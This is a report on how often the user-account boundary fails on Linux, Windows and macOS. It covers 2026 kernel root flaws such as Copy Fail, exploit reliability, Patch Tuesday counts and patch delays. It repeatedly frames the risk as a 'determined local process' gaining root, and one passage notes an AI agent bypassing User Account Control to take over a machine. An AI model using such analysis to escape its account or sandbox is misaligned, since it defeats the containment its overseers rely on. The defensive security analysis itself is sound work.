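GhostLock has been present longer than any other flaw in the table with a known starting date. Nebula Security's *IonStack part II* (2026) reports that it has been in every major distribution since 2011 and describes an exploit that works 97% of the time without special settings or privileges. Whittaker (2026), in *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011*, says the exploit gains root in about five seconds. The Seoul team reports a 99% success rate for Bad Epoll.

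These success rates come from the people who wrote the exploits, working on kernels they had prepared for. Still, both exploits are more reliable than kernel exploits are reputed to be. If a failed attempt leaves the machine running and each attempt is independent, an exploit that works 97% of the time has less than a one in a thousand chance of failing twice in a row. Bad Epoll's exploit can retry without crashing the system. On a vulnerable machine, a determined local process with either exploit is therefore likely to become root.

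### How long the flaws had been there

For ten of the local flaws, it is known at least roughly how long they stayed hidden. Bad Epoll had the shortest period, about three years. ZcopyReaper entered the kernel with version 4.17 in 2018, about eight years before the fix. Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that cites The Hacker News, reports that Dirty Frag affected nearly every major distribution of the past nine years, about the same span as Copy Fail. GhostLock stayed hidden for 15 years and SCTPhantom for 18. Manizada's four flaws stayed hidden for between 10 and 21 years.

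The median of these ten is between 10 and 12.5 years, depending on where the middle two of Manizada's four fall. That is about twice the 5.4 years that Przymus and colleagues found for kernel CVEs in general. Old flaws affect more machines, which makes them more attractive to researchers and more newsworthy. Reporters are also more likely to mention a flaw's age when the flaw is old, so the other nine named local flaws may well be younger.

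Even so, the flaws overlapped because they stayed hidden for so long. Nine of the ten, all except Bad Epoll, were in the kernel by the end of 2018. From then until the fixes of 2026, a Linux machine whose kernel included the relevant modules could have contained all nine at once, even with every available update installed. The number of new exploits published each year was much lower than the number of ways to gain root that already existed.

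Nelhage reached a similar conclusion from his seven flaws in 2010. He wrote that whatever kernel people had been running had contained flaws that gave root access and that they did not know about. He also bet that a few more from the 2.4 series had yet to be found. The oldest of Manizada's four flaws dates from about 2005, which is slightly too recent to prove him right, but it was already in the kernel when he wrote.

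### Were attackers using them?

There is evidence that attackers have used three of the 19 named local flaws. The tracker marks Copy Fail and Bad Epoll as exploited, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed CVE-2026-53266 as exploited on 18 September. The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Three Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) reports that nobody had explained how attackers were using CVE-2026-53266, though the Linux vendor Red Hat knew of public exploits.

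CISA listed two other kernel flaws the same day. Local users could crash the machine with either one, and one could also expose the contents of memory. A count of root exploits excludes both, although attackers evidently found them useful.

An entry of "none" in the table's last column is weak evidence that no attacks happened. The Hacker News reported no attacks with Manizada's four flaws on the day he published them, when there had hardly been time for any. CISA listed Copy Fail two days after its exploit appeared. In early May, Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* predicted that reports of attacks with that flaw would surface soon, but by July the tracker still had none. Attackers may have preferred Copy Fail, or attacks with Dirty Frag may have gone unnoticed. Some of these attacks are also hard to detect afterwards. For example, pedit COW changes a program's copy in memory, so a normal check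 of the file on disk may find nothing wrong.

### Privileged programs outside the kernel

Both Google's prizes and the collection by Hu and colleagues cover only the kernel. Privileged programs have no comparable record.

The best-known recent case is in sudo, which lets approved users run commands as root and comes with most Linux distributions. In June 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-32463, that had been in sudo for about two years and let local users become root without any such approval. CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities that September.

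At least three more such flaws became public in the first seven months of 2026, or about one every ten weeks: two in Ubuntu's snap software, in March and July, and the PackageKit flaw in April. CIFSwitch could be a fourth, since the Wisconsin tracker places it in cifs-utils, a package of tools outside the kernel. The true rate is probably higher, because these programs differ between distributions and a flaw in one seldom makes international news.

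For the same reason, each flaw affects fewer machines. The July flaw in snap-confine, for example, endangered Ubuntu desktops but not typical Fedora servers.

### Mistakes that never get a CVE

Nobody publishes a yearly count of configuration mistakes that lead to root. These mistakes are specific to individual machines, so the people who find them tell only the owners.

The nearest thing to a figure comes from NetSPI, a company that tests clients' security by breaking in. In an undated blog post, it reported finding insecurely configured NFS file servers in about half of its tests of internal networks. Such a server can let an ordinary user become root, though not every insecure NFS setting does. The share of machines with the mistake could be far lower than half, because a single one is enough for a network to be counted. If a typical network had 1,000 machines and each had an independent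 0.07% chance of the mistake, about half of networks would contain at least one.

The figure also covers only one kind of mistake, and NetSPI's clients may not be typical. Passwords in readable files, scheduled jobs that ordinary users can edit and overly permissive sudo rules would all add to the total. A local process can check for many of these in minutes without needing a software flaw. The rates below exclude these mistakes.

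### From a list of flaws to a monthly rate

Copy Fail became public on 29 April 2026. In the little over seven months from then to early December, the 19 named local flaws and the rest of the September batch add up to 36 to 40 flaws, or slightly fewer if some appear twice. How often a local process gained a new option depends on what counts as an option.

| What counts | Number since 29 April | Average rate |
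|---|---|---|
| Every local flaw with a demonstrated exploit | 36 to 40 | About 5 a month |
| Each date on which one or more became public | About 14 | About 2 a month |
| Flaws with wide reach that need no rarely used module | 5 | One every six weeks |

The five in the last row are Copy Fail, Dirty Frag, Bad Epoll, GhostLock and ZDI-CAN-33367. Choosing them takes some judgement, and adding the three September flaws that need only user namespaces would make eight, or slightly more than one a month. The last row is the fairest comparison with Nelhage's list, because he also concentrated on flaws that affected many default configurations. Five in seven months is about eight a year, or six times his rate of 1.4.

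The first row depends heavily on the September batch, which was a single announcement. Without it, the rate would be about two and a half flaws a month. One kernel update may also fix 20 flaws, and a local process needs only one flaw that works. For both reasons, the number of separate dates is more informative than the number of flaws.

Publicity affects which flaws are in the table. Most have a memorable name and press coverage, while an exploit that a researcher quietly files with Google has neither. If kernelCTF continued at 20 to 40 flaws a year, it would have produced 12 to 24 in these seven months, but the table lists only Bad Epoll and GhostLock as prizewinners. The University of Wisconsin's tracker also missed GhostLock, even though it has an entry for 7 July, the day Nebula Security published the flaw. The table has almost nothing from the months before Copy Fail because flaws got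 less publicity then, so starting the count at 29 April is safer than dividing by the whole year.

Prize money raises the count because it pays people to turn flaws into working attacks that might otherwise have remained theoretical. Prizes make the count more accurate, since the flaws exist anyway and a determined local process could exploit them even if nobody had been paid to write an attack.

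Possible duplicates are harder to count consistently. SC Media's *2 Linux kernel flaw PoCs published, enabling local privilege escalation* describes DirtyClone as a variant of Dirty Frag, and ZDI-CAN-33367 is in code that the fix for Dirty Frag missed. They are separate flaws for estimating how often the user boundary fails, though a count of programming mistakes might group them. A machine with the May fix for Dirty Frag was still open to ZDI-CAN-33367 in October, so a process that had failed to get root in May would have had a new way to get it.

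## How do Windows and macOS accounts compare?

Windows and macOS restrict an ordinary account in much the same way as Linux, but the public evidence about how often those restrictions fail is different. Most recorded Linux root exploits come from researchers who published a working attack. For Windows, the best evidence is Microsoft's monthly list of fixes, which marks the flaws that attackers were already using. Apple also reports when it has heard of attacks, but its lists are harder to turn into a failure rate.

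### Which Windows failures does Microsoft fix?

Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance for a reported Windows flaw if the flaw defeats the purpose of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. It usually does so on the second Tuesday of the month, known as Patch Tuesday. It considers other flaws for the next version of Windows, though it sometimes makes exceptions.

Microsoft commits to fixing flaws in the user, process, session and kernel boundaries. It also commits to fixing flaws in the permission checks on individual files and in the AppContainer sandbox, which restricts an app more tightly than its user's account does.

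Microsoft does not promise updates for bypasses of protections it calls defence in depth, such as the random placement of programs in memory, which makes attacks less predictable. It reasons that a bypass gains an attacker nothing without a flaw in a real boundary or a user who can be tricked. That is fair for any single protection, but a bypass can make an unreliable boundary flaw reliable. Because the bypass gets no update by default, it may never appear in the monthly counts.

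### From User Account Control to Administrator protection

The first account on a home computer is normally an administrator account. With Windows User Account Control, programs in that account run with reduced rights until the user approves more. An approved program still runs under the same account as the user's other programs, so a hostile program has many ways to interfere with it.

Administrator protection, a newer feature of Windows 11, runs administrative tasks under a hidden account that Windows creates for the purpose. According to Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026), the user approves each task through Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in system, and Windows withdraws the extra rights when the program ends. An account boundary therefore separates the approved program from a hostile program in the user's session.

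Microsoft at first called Administrator protection a new security boundary, promised to fix any reported security bugs in it, and hoped to turn it on by default "very soon" (Holdsworth, 2024, *Administrator protection on Windows 11*). Google Project Zero (2026), a team that looks for unknown flaws, found nine ways around it, all of which Microsoft has fixed. Five came from Windows' support for accessibility tools, which had long been a weakness of User Account Control.

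By August 2026, Microsoft had weakened its promise about Administrator protection. The feature "is not classified as a formal security boundary" and is off by default, according to Microsoft's *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026). It was still off by default in the next annual release, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (2026).

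In practice, Microsoft has kept fixing Administrator Protection. STAR Labs' *Windows Administrator Protection* (2026) records a bypass that received a CVE, a severity score of 7.8 and an official fix, with no known attacks. Whether Microsoft calls something a boundary is therefore an imperfect guide to what it will fix.

A program with its own standard account, like the one Microsoft's preview gives to AI agents, has no administrator rights to unlock. But if an agent started from an administrator's session gets around User Account Control, it can take over the machine without crossing anything that Microsoft counts as a boundary. Administrator protection does not yet cover Microsoft's cloud-hosted desktops, where the company advises customers to use standard accounts.

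### As many elevation flaws in a month as in a year

Microsoft labels each flaw by what an attacker gains from it. The label "elevation of privilege" covers flaws that give an attacker more access than they should have, including local privilege escalation. Tenable counted 1,130 CVEs in the 2025 Patch Tuesday releases, up from 1,009 in 2024 but below the record of 1,245 in 2020. Elevation of privilege flaws made up 38.3% of the 2025 total, or about 433 (36 a month).

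The early months of 2026 looked similar. CyberScoop's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday matches last year’s zero-day high* reported 59 flaws in February, and the counts in *Microsoft Patch Tuesday, March 2026* (2026) add up to 79, including 44 elevation flaws. The totals then rose steeply. Qualys' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday, September 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) gives 570 for July, 400 for August and 974 for September. Otto's *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (2026) gives 1,413 for October, and Krebs' *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives 1,093 for November, including 535 elevation flaws.

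| Patch Tuesday in 2026 | Flaws fixed | Elevation of privilege | Elevation flaws exploited before a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 59 | Unclear | 2 |
| March | 79 | 44 | Unclear |
| June | Unclear | Unclear | 1 |
| July | 570 | Unclear | Unclear |
| August | About 400 | Unclear | 0 or 1 |
| September | 964 to 974 | About 431 | 2 |
| October | 1,413 | Unclear | 0 or 1 |
| November | 1,093 | 535 | 0 |

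A Tenable researcher quoted in *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* (Greig, 2026) put the year's total by November at more than 5,160. The five releases from July to November account for about 4,450 of that total, leaving about 700 for the first six months.

Tenable's *Microsoft's September 2026 Patch Tuesday addresses 964 CVEs (CVE-2026-81963, CVE-2026-85880)* (2026) puts elevation-of-privilege flaws at 44.7% of September's total, or about 431, almost exactly as many as in all of 2025. Krebs reports that Microsoft credits AI with helping it find so many bugs. As with Linux, the jump reflects changes in the search for bugs more than any sudden decline in code quality.

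Not all of these flaws would help a program in a standard Windows account. Some elevation flaws aren't local. *The November 2026 Security Update Review* (Childs, 2026) describes one in Azure OpenAI, a cloud service, that an attacker could use over the internet without an account. Another, from September, let someone with a mailbox on an Exchange server get into other people's mailboxes. Of the 1,094 CVEs that Otto found in Microsoft's formal November list, 726 were in Windows and 174 in Office. If Windows had the same share of the elevation flaws, it would have about 355 of November's 535. The real number is probably higher, because Office flaws more often let an attacker run code through a malicious document.

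### Why November has several totals

Most of the November totals are very close. Childs, who calls the overall count "a bit confusing", gives about 1,090. Krebs and Greig give 1,093, which Greig links to a post by Microsoft. Otto gives 1,094, and gHale (2026), in *November’s Patch Tuesday Clears 64 Critical Vulnerabilities*, reports 1,095 from the security group Cisco Talos. These small differences could come from late changes to Microsoft's list or from decisions about one or two odd entries.

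The outlier is the count of 1,235 flaws, which appears in both *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (Muncaster, 2026) and *Microsoft Fixes 1235 Security Vulnerabilities And 1 Zero-Day Vulnerability* (Nair, 2026). Even 1,235 would not be a record, since October's total was higher.

Muncaster counts 536 elevation flaws, only one more than Krebs, so for the user boundary it hardly matters which total is right. Nearly all of the 142 extra flaws must be of other kinds, possibly flaws in Chromium, the open-source browser code that Google maintains and Microsoft uses in Edge. Some counts of Microsoft's fixes include Chromium flaws and others leave them out. Krebs reports that a Chrome release a week earlier had fixed 213 flaws, enough to account for the gap, but neither Muncaster nor Nair says where the extra flaws came from.

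September's counts also differed, but by less. Tenable counted 964 flaws, Cisco Talos' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday for September 2026* (2026) counted 973 and Qualys counted 974. For August, Petri's *Microsoft’s August 2026 Patch Tuesday Addresses 62 Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026) gave a total of 398 and Cybersecurity News (2026) gave 394. Counts normally differ by a few per cent, so only large changes between months are informative.

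### Attacks that came before the fix

The number of elevation flaws that attackers used before Microsoft had a fix is far smaller. Tenable counted 24 exploited zero-days in 2025, and 15 of them were elevation flaws, or about one every three and a half weeks. Attackers used at least two of these to help spread ransomware. An intruder who tricks an employee into running a program gets only that employee's access, and often needs an elevation flaw to go further.

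Attackers were already exploiting six of the flaws Microsoft fixed in February 2026. Two were elevation flaws, one in the software that draws windows on the screen and one in Remote Desktop. A review archived by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, and apparently written for June, lists one exploited flaw, in Microsoft's Defender security software. Both of September's exploited flaws gave an attacker SYSTEM privileges, and one was in the part of Windows that installs updates. October had one exploited flaw, but Otto doesn't give its type. November's one exploited flaw was in Outlook and helped attackers steal login details, so it does not count here.

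The four months with a clear figure had a total of five exploited elevation flaws, or 1.25 a month, the same as the average for 2025. Four months is a small sample, and the missing months could change the result, but there is no sign that such attacks have grown in step with the fixes. Microsoft fixed about 15 times as many elevation flaws in November as in an average month of 2025, and nobody is known to have been exploiting any of them.

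Childs warns against taking too much comfort from November. He argues that fewer zero-day attacks do not mean fewer attacks, because AI is better at working out a flaw from its patch than at finding new flaws in closed-source software. An attacker who works from a patch starts after Patch Tuesday, too late for Microsoft to label the flaw "exploited" on the day of release. The label also covers only attacks that Microsoft knows about.

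These counts can still give a rough idea of how often somebody could exploit an elevation flaw on an up-to-date Windows machine. If attackers found 15 such flaws a year and used each for a month before the fix, an average of 1.25 would be in use at any moment. The month is an invented figure, since the true time is rarely known. If the flaws came and went independently, at least one would be in use about 70% of the time, or about 98% if attackers typically had three months. A determined local process would benefit only if it had one of those exploits or could find the same flaw itself.

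### What Apple promises, and what has failed

macOS is a Unix system, so its accounts work much like those on Linux. A standard user can install apps and change personal settings but cannot add other users or change their settings. An administrator can do both. The root account exists, but people cannot log in to it unless an administrator enables it.

Apple describes these protections in a security guide but, unlike Microsoft, does not sort them into boundaries that it will service and features that it won't. Its fixes show more clearly what it treats as a failure, and in some respects it sets itself a harder task than Microsoft does. Since 2015, System Integrity Protection has stopped even root from changing protected system files. In 2023 Apple fixed a flaw, found by Microsoft, that let a program with root access bypass this protection. Microsoft, by contrast, does not regard an administrator's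 access to the Windows kernel as a failure.

macOS also restricts apps within a single account. An app normally needs the user's consent to read certain folders, such as Documents, or to use the camera, and Apple fixes ways around these checks as security flaws. On a traditional Linux desktop, any program can read whatever its user can.

Apple's updates include a sentence on each flaw's effect, such as "an app may be able to gain root privileges." They have no equivalent of the elevation label and no severity scores, so someone who wanted a yearly total would have to read each entry and decide which flaws to count together. A flaw that lets an app run code in the kernel, for example, clearly belongs with those that give root, because a determined local process could control the machine with either.

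Apple notes when it has heard that attackers may have used a flaw. In September 2021 it fixed a kernel flaw that attackers had already used against Mac users who visited certain Hong Kong websites. In August 2022 it fixed another that could give an app control of the kernel, and said attackers might have exploited it. In January 2025 it fixed a third flaw, which could let a malicious app gain more privileges, but the attacks Apple had heard of were against older versions of iOS.

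That last case shows why counting is difficult. macOS and the iPhone's iOS share much of their code, so one flaw can appear in the updates for both even if attackers have only used it on phones. These cases prove that the boundary on a Mac can fail against real attackers, but they are too few and too loosely selected to give a yearly rate, and they do not cover 2026.

### Can the three systems be ranked?

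The number of fixes in these updates is a poor basis for comparing macOS with Windows, because the updates differ in scope. Krebs reports that Apple's update in the week of November's Patch Tuesday fixed at least nine flaws across several of its systems, while Microsoft's fixed 1,093. Apple's was an extra update between regular ones, and the fixes Krebs describes concern group chats in iMessage. Microsoft's covered a month of work on Windows, Office, cloud services and much else.

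Windows and Linux look almost equal by this measure, but only because the two counts cover different things. At November's rate, Microsoft would fix about 8,700 Windows flaws a year. At the rate of its latest release, the Linux kernel would receive more than 10,000 CVEs a year. The kernel's developers assign a CVE to almost any bug that might affect security, but their count leaves out privileged programs such as sudo. Microsoft's count includes the programs and services that come with Windows, but its servicing rules exclude many weaknesses.

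Known attacks suggest the opposite. Attackers used 15 Windows elevation flaws as zero-days in 2025, while CISA added only three Linux kernel flaws exploitable from an ordinary account to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities that year. Some of those three had been public for years, so counting only zero-days would widen the gap. But ransomware gangs break into many offices, where most computers run Windows, and Microsoft sells security software that reports attacks on its customers' machines. More attackers and better detection would both raise the Windows figure, even if Windows were no easier to break.

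Windows had fewer demonstrated exploits than Linux, which had 36 to 40 in a little over seven months of 2026, but differences in research effort distort this comparison. Google's prizes encourage researchers to publish working attacks on the Linux kernel, whose source code anyone can read. Researchers who study Windows mostly have to work from compiled programs, which is slower, and they may report a flaw without releasing an attack. macOS falls between the two, because Apple publishes the source code of its kernel but not of much of the rest of the system.

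Closed source also makes it hard to tell how old the flaws are. Outsiders can roughly estimate a flaw's age by testing old versions of Windows or macOS, but only Microsoft and Apple have the full history of changes. As a result, neither system has a figure comparable to the median age of 5.4 years for Linux kernel CVEs.

For these reasons, the evidence does not support choosing one of the three systems because its accounts are harder to escape. It does show that a fully updated Windows machine is not normally safe from a program in a standard account. In 2025, attackers were caught using at least 15 flaws that let such a program escape its account on an updated machine, and they may have used others that went undetected.

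## How long does a known flaw stay open?

A published flaw still gives root on every machine that runs the old code. Fixing it on one machine takes several steps by different people. A researcher reports the flaw privately, a developer writes a fix, and the software's maintainers publish it and assign a CVE number. At some point the researcher describes the flaw in public, often with a working exploit. Once an installable update is available, the machine's owner has to install it and, for a kernel flaw, usually reboot.

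The exposure window lasts from the release of a public exploit until the machine reboots with the fix installed. The earlier steps determine how much work remains when the window opens. Microsoft handles most of them itself and normally publishes a flaw's record and its update on the same Patch Tuesday, so owners can start installing at once. On Linux, the kernel project publishes a fix, and each distribution then builds its own kernel package from it. The gap between the kernel fix and the distribution packages can be long, as it was for Copy Fail.

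### Five weeks from report to exploit

Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) gives most of the dates. Researchers at the security company Theori contacted the kernel's developers on 23 March 2026. Two days later both sides were reviewing patches, and on 1 April the fix entered the main source code. The process took nine days, which is quick, and it helped that the fix mostly reversed a change from 2017.

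The kernel security team considers its work finished once a fix is merged. In *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, Greg Kroah-Hartman, posting as Greg KH (2026), explained that the team sorts reports, brings in the developer responsible for the code and gets a fix merged as soon as possible. It announces nothing to anyone, however serious the flaw.

The CVE followed on 22 April, three weeks after the fix. Another group of volunteers assigns CVE numbers, and the two groups do not coordinate. Greg KH wrote in a later message that a number usually comes about a month after the fix reaches a public release, though anyone can ask for one sooner.

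The fix also had to reach older kernels. Many distributions build on a long-term version that is a year or more old, and developers have to adapt ("backport") each fix to it. One such version is 6.12, which the kernels of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 and SUSE 16 are based on. According to ice-ice-bear (2026), a personal blog that followed the problem on Amazon's cloud, 6.12 received the fix only about ten hours before users discussed it on 1 May. By then the exploit had been public for at least a day.

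That timing weakens one defence of the kernel project. When a critic called its disclosure process hostile, Kroah-Hartman asked whether she meant hostile to distributions that do not follow the stable kernel releases. But a distribution that had adopted every 6.12 release on the day it came out would still have been vulnerable on 29 April.

On that day Theori published a blog post, a technical write-up and a working exploit. A version for Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing attacks, appeared within hours, so using the flaw no longer took much skill.

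### A public fix that few people noticed

Kernel developers work in the open, so anyone could read the fix for Copy Fail for 28 days before the disclosure. Someone who compares the code before and after a fix can often work out the mistake and build an attack. AI systems are good at this kind of comparison, so a long gap between fix and update is more dangerous than it used to be.

The main protection during those 28 days was that the change looked routine. Its description presented it as a way to simplify the code by removing an optimisation that brought no benefit, with no mention of root access. The CVE record repeated this text because the CVE team copies descriptions directly from the developers' notes. Greg KH conceded that the result is sometimes "horrid", but said that nothing else is practical with so many fixes and that the team gladly accepts corrections.

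A dull description misleads distributions as well as attackers about how serious a flaw is. Red Hat learned of Copy Fail on 22 April, when the CVE appeared, and rated it only "Moderate". Three days later the kernel's CVE team gave it a severity score of 7.8. Kroah-Hartman thought the score should have alerted people, since the team scores few of its CVEs.

Alexander Peslyak, founder of the security project Openwall, tested that claim in *CVE-2026-31431*, written under his pseudonym Solar Designer (2026). He searched the CVE team's records and found that the team had given 168 flaws scores from 7.1 to 9.8 that Saturday. Copy Fail was near the bottom of that range, and the explanation of its score did not suggest that an exploit was days away.

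Linux distributors have a private mailing list, linux-distros, for advance notice of serious flaws. Help Net Security's *Nine-year-old Linux kernel flaw enables reliable local privilege escalation (CVE-2026-31431)* repeats the researchers' statement that they had notified distributions in advance. That statement is hard to reconcile with Red Hat's timeline, and Solar Designer, who took part in the discussion on behalf of the distributors, wrote that nobody had notified them.

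He asked the kernel team to give linux-distros about a week's warning, and never more than 14 days, of the few flaws it knows will attract attention. Emily Shepherd, the critic who had called the process hostile, argued that it leaves reporters too much of the work of coordinating a response, which the kernel project is better placed to do. Kroah-Hartman answered that reporters do not have to coordinate anything. He does not want anyone to contact linux-distros, because he thinks doing so causes more problems than it is worth. He also said that keeping reports within a small group would slow the fixes, since the people who know the code best have to write them.

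Meanwhile, researchers are giving up on the list. The security company Qualys announced in March 2026 that it would coordinate kernel flaws only with the kernel's own team, because the list's rules and the team's differ so much. It did so even though, in the case it had just handled, early notice had let distributors test the patches and prepare their kernels.

### When did each distribution have a fix?

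On the day of disclosure, CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026) warned that no distribution had shipped a fixed kernel. That was slightly too broad. The newest Ubuntu, 26.04, was never affected, and Tenable listed Arch Linux as patched by 30 April, but most servers run neither of these.

AlmaLinux is a free operating system built to match Red Hat's. It normally waits for Red Hat's fixes, but this time its technical committee decided not to. A developer built patched kernels for every supported release on the day of disclosure, volunteers tested them, and AlmaLinux (2026) released them on the evening of 1 May. Red Hat released its first fix three days later.

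Debian was about as fast. It released the fix for Debian 12 on 1 May and for Debian 11 on 2 May, according to notices reproduced by Linux Compatible (2026) and in Hutchings's *Debian alert DLA-4560-1 (kernel)* (2026). The Debian 12 update closed about 300 CVEs, so an owner who delayed it because of one supposedly minor flaw also delayed the fixes for all the others. SUSE's *Security update for the Linux Kernel* (2026) came out on 2 May for one of its newer products. The update for the real-time version of an older product followed on 4 May, according to LinuxSecurity's *SUSE Linux Kernel Important Copy Fail Security Issue 2026-1678-1* (2026).

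| System | Fixed kernel available in 2026 | Days after the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Arch Linux | By 30 April | 1 or less |
| AlmaLinux 8, 9 and 10 | 1 May | 2 |
| Debian 12 | 1 May | 2 |
| Debian 11 | 2 May | 3 |
| SUSE Linux Micro 6.2 | 2 May | 3 |
| Fedora | By 4 May | 5 or less |
| SUSE Linux Enterprise 15 SP7, real-time kernel | 4 May | 5 |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 | 4 May | 5 |
| Amazon Linux | 5 May | 6 |
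| Rocky Linux 8, 9 and 10 | Expected by 8 May | Up to 9 |
| Ubuntu 20.04, 22.04, 25.10, and 24.04 with the newer kernel | 19 May | 20 |
| Ubuntu 24.04, certified kernel for Microsoft's cloud | 4 June | 36 |
| Ubuntu, one of the kernels for Amazon's cloud | 18 June | 50 |

The Rocky Linux date comes from Linuxfabrik's *Kernel Vulnerability 'Copy Fail' (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026), which also records that Red Hat had fixed all its affected products by 13 May. The Fedora date is from Help Net Security, and the Amazon Linux date is from ice-ice-bear.

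Ubuntu's kernel fixes were by far the slowest. They came in *USN-8277-1* (2026) for the newest kernels, *USN-8279-1* (2026) for version 22.04 and *USN-8280-1* (2026) for 20.04. Ubuntu maintains dozens of kernels, with separate ones for the main cloud providers, the Raspberry Pi and other special uses. It had to update each of them, so some owners had a fix available a month before others. The last two rows of the table come from Zaiden (2026), in *[USN-8393-1] Linux kernel (Azure FIPS) vulnerabilities* and Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026061862* (2026).

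Going by these dates, if distributors had received the week's warning that Solar Designer wanted and had worked at the same speed, most systems in the table would have had a fixed kernel ready when the exploit came out. Ubuntu's kernels would still not have been ready.

Services built on a distribution add a further delay. Amazon Linux had its fix on 5 May, and Amazon's ready-made image for running containers had it the next day. *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (2026), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gave later deadlines for other services. Fixes for Fargate, which runs customers' containers for them, were due by 15 May for one version and 19 May for another. The fix for EMR, a data-processing service, was due by 20 May, three weeks after the exploit. Customers of a fully managed service cannot install a new kernel themselves, so they have to wait.

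### Installed but not running

Installing a fix accounts for little of the delay on an ordinary Ubuntu machine. Ubuntu versions since 16.04 install security updates automatically by default, within 24 hours of release, according to Stanescu (2026) in *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*.

The wait for a reboot can be much longer. A machine loads its kernel into memory when it starts, and an update replaces only the copy on disk, so the old kernel, with its flaw, keeps running until somebody restarts the machine. Ubuntu's automatic updates still leave the restart to the owner, and many owners put it off because it interrupts everything the machine is doing. The May update also required owners who had added kernel modules from other companies to recompile and reinstall them.

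Cloud customers can also keep running a flawed kernel after a fix exists. AWS said that SageMaker notebooks, which researchers use for data analysis and machine learning, would include the fixed kernel if customers created or restarted them after 15 May. It promised to start patching existing notebooks too, but advised customers to restart theirs.

Between a kernel update and the reboot, a machine has the patched kernel installed but is still running the vulnerable one. Stanescu gives one command that lists the installed kernels and another that shows which kernel is running, because the two can differ. An inventory that reads only installed packages will count such a machine as safe, so a study of patching speed that relies on this kind of inventory will underestimate the exposure window.

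Vendors' notices show when a fix became available, but not how many machines were running it a week or a month later. The spread of delays matters as much as the typical delay. Suppose that each week, half of the still-vulnerable machines in a group of 1,000 reboot into the fixed kernel. The median delay is seven days, but after four weeks about 62 machines are still vulnerable, and a local process on one of them has had a month to use a public exploit. Any group of machines with a few neglected servers will have a similar long tail.

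### Closing the hole without a new kernel

An owner can sometimes disable the flawed code before a fix is ready. Much of the Linux kernel comes in modules, which the system loads only when something needs them. On many distributions, the Copy Fail flaw was in a module that few programs used. CERT-EU advised owners to block the module immediately and noted that this would not affect disk encryption or SSH, the standard tool for logging in to a server remotely.

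Ubuntu blocked the module for its users with *USN-8226-1* (2026), dated 30 April, which stopped the module-loading tool from loading it. Machines with automatic updates received the change within about a day. For many of them, the block could shorten the exposure window from at least 20 days to about two, a bigger improvement than any distribution achieved by building its kernel faster. The process was not fully automatic, because the module might already be in memory. Removing it can fail if a program is using it, and then only a reboot helps.

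Other owners had to block the module themselves. On 1 May Amazon's support staff could not give a date for a patch, but they published instructions for blocking the module. ice-ice-bear describes a user who applied them to a whole cluster of servers with a single command on 2 May, three days before Amazon released its fixed kernel. SUSE published similar instructions while it prepared its updates.

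Blocking was harder on some systems. Red Hat builds this code into the kernel, so there is no separate module to block. Its customers could turn off the affected function with a startup setting, but that takes effect only at the next boot. They therefore had to reboot once for the workaround and again for the fix. One user reported that the block could not be applied to Bottlerocket, Amazon's stripped-down system for running containers, because its files are read-only.

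Removing a temporary block too early can also reopen a flaw. Ubuntu planned to withdraw its block once the fixed kernels were out. A machine that had installed every update but not yet rebooted could then become vulnerable again. Stanescu told owners to make sure they had both upgraded the kernel and restarted.

Live patching avoids the reboot by replacing the flawed part of the kernel in memory while the machine keeps running. CloudLinux, which sells a system for web hosting companies, had already released live patches for Copy Fail when its fixed kernels for versions 9 and 10 were still in beta. Customers using live patching were therefore protected earlier and without interruption.

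Live patches sometimes arrive after ordinary updates. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026050908* (2026) dates a live patch for SUSE Linux Enterprise 15 SP7 to 9 May, ten days after the exploit. The real-time kernel for the same release got its ordinary update on 4 May. The two notices cover different kernels, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an owner willing to reboot promptly might have been safe five days sooner. Live patching helps most on machines whose owners would otherwise wait weeks to restart.

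### How soon did attacks begin?

Attackers began using Copy Fail before most of the distributions had fixed it. UCLA passed on a report of real attacks on 30 April, one day after the disclosure, and CISA listed the flaw as exploited the next day. Red Hat, Amazon and Ubuntu had no fixed kernels for their affected systems on either date. Most of the early activity was testing, so this is evidence that attempts began quickly, but not that many break-ins followed. GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, lists the flaw's use by ransomware gangs as unknown.

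CISA gave US federal agencies until 15 May to deal with the flaw. The kernel fix for Ubuntu 22.04 came four days after that deadline, so an agency using that version could not have met it by updating the kernel. But the order also accepted a vendor's temporary measures, so blocking the module would have been enough to comply.

Copy Fail is at one end of a very wide range. The kernel flaw that CISA listed only after four years is at the other end. So are the flaws that attackers apparently used before disclosure, which come from Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data on all kinds of software.

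An average over such cases would not be very informative, because the first known attack is only the first one somebody noticed, and successful local attacks are easy to miss. The date also depends on what attackers already have, since a gang with one reliable root exploit has little reason to adopt the next. For a flaw like Copy Fail, with a reliable public exploit that works almost everywhere, the safe assumption is that attacks could begin within a day. A determined local process may need less time, because it is already on the machine and only has to obtain the exploit.

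### Three flaws that took a different course

The fix for Copy Fail came out four weeks before the exploit, but most distributions did not ship it in that time. For other flaws, the timing can be worse or much better.

The discoverer of Dirty Frag had agreed to an embargo, keeping the flaw secret until a set date so that others could prepare. Techzine's *It's raining Linux vulnerabilities* reports that a third party worked out the flaw from the kernel's unannounced fix, and that the discoverer then had to publish early, on 7 May. Because the leak came from the public source code, warning fewer people privately would not have prevented it, but a shorter gap between the fix and the planned disclosure might have.

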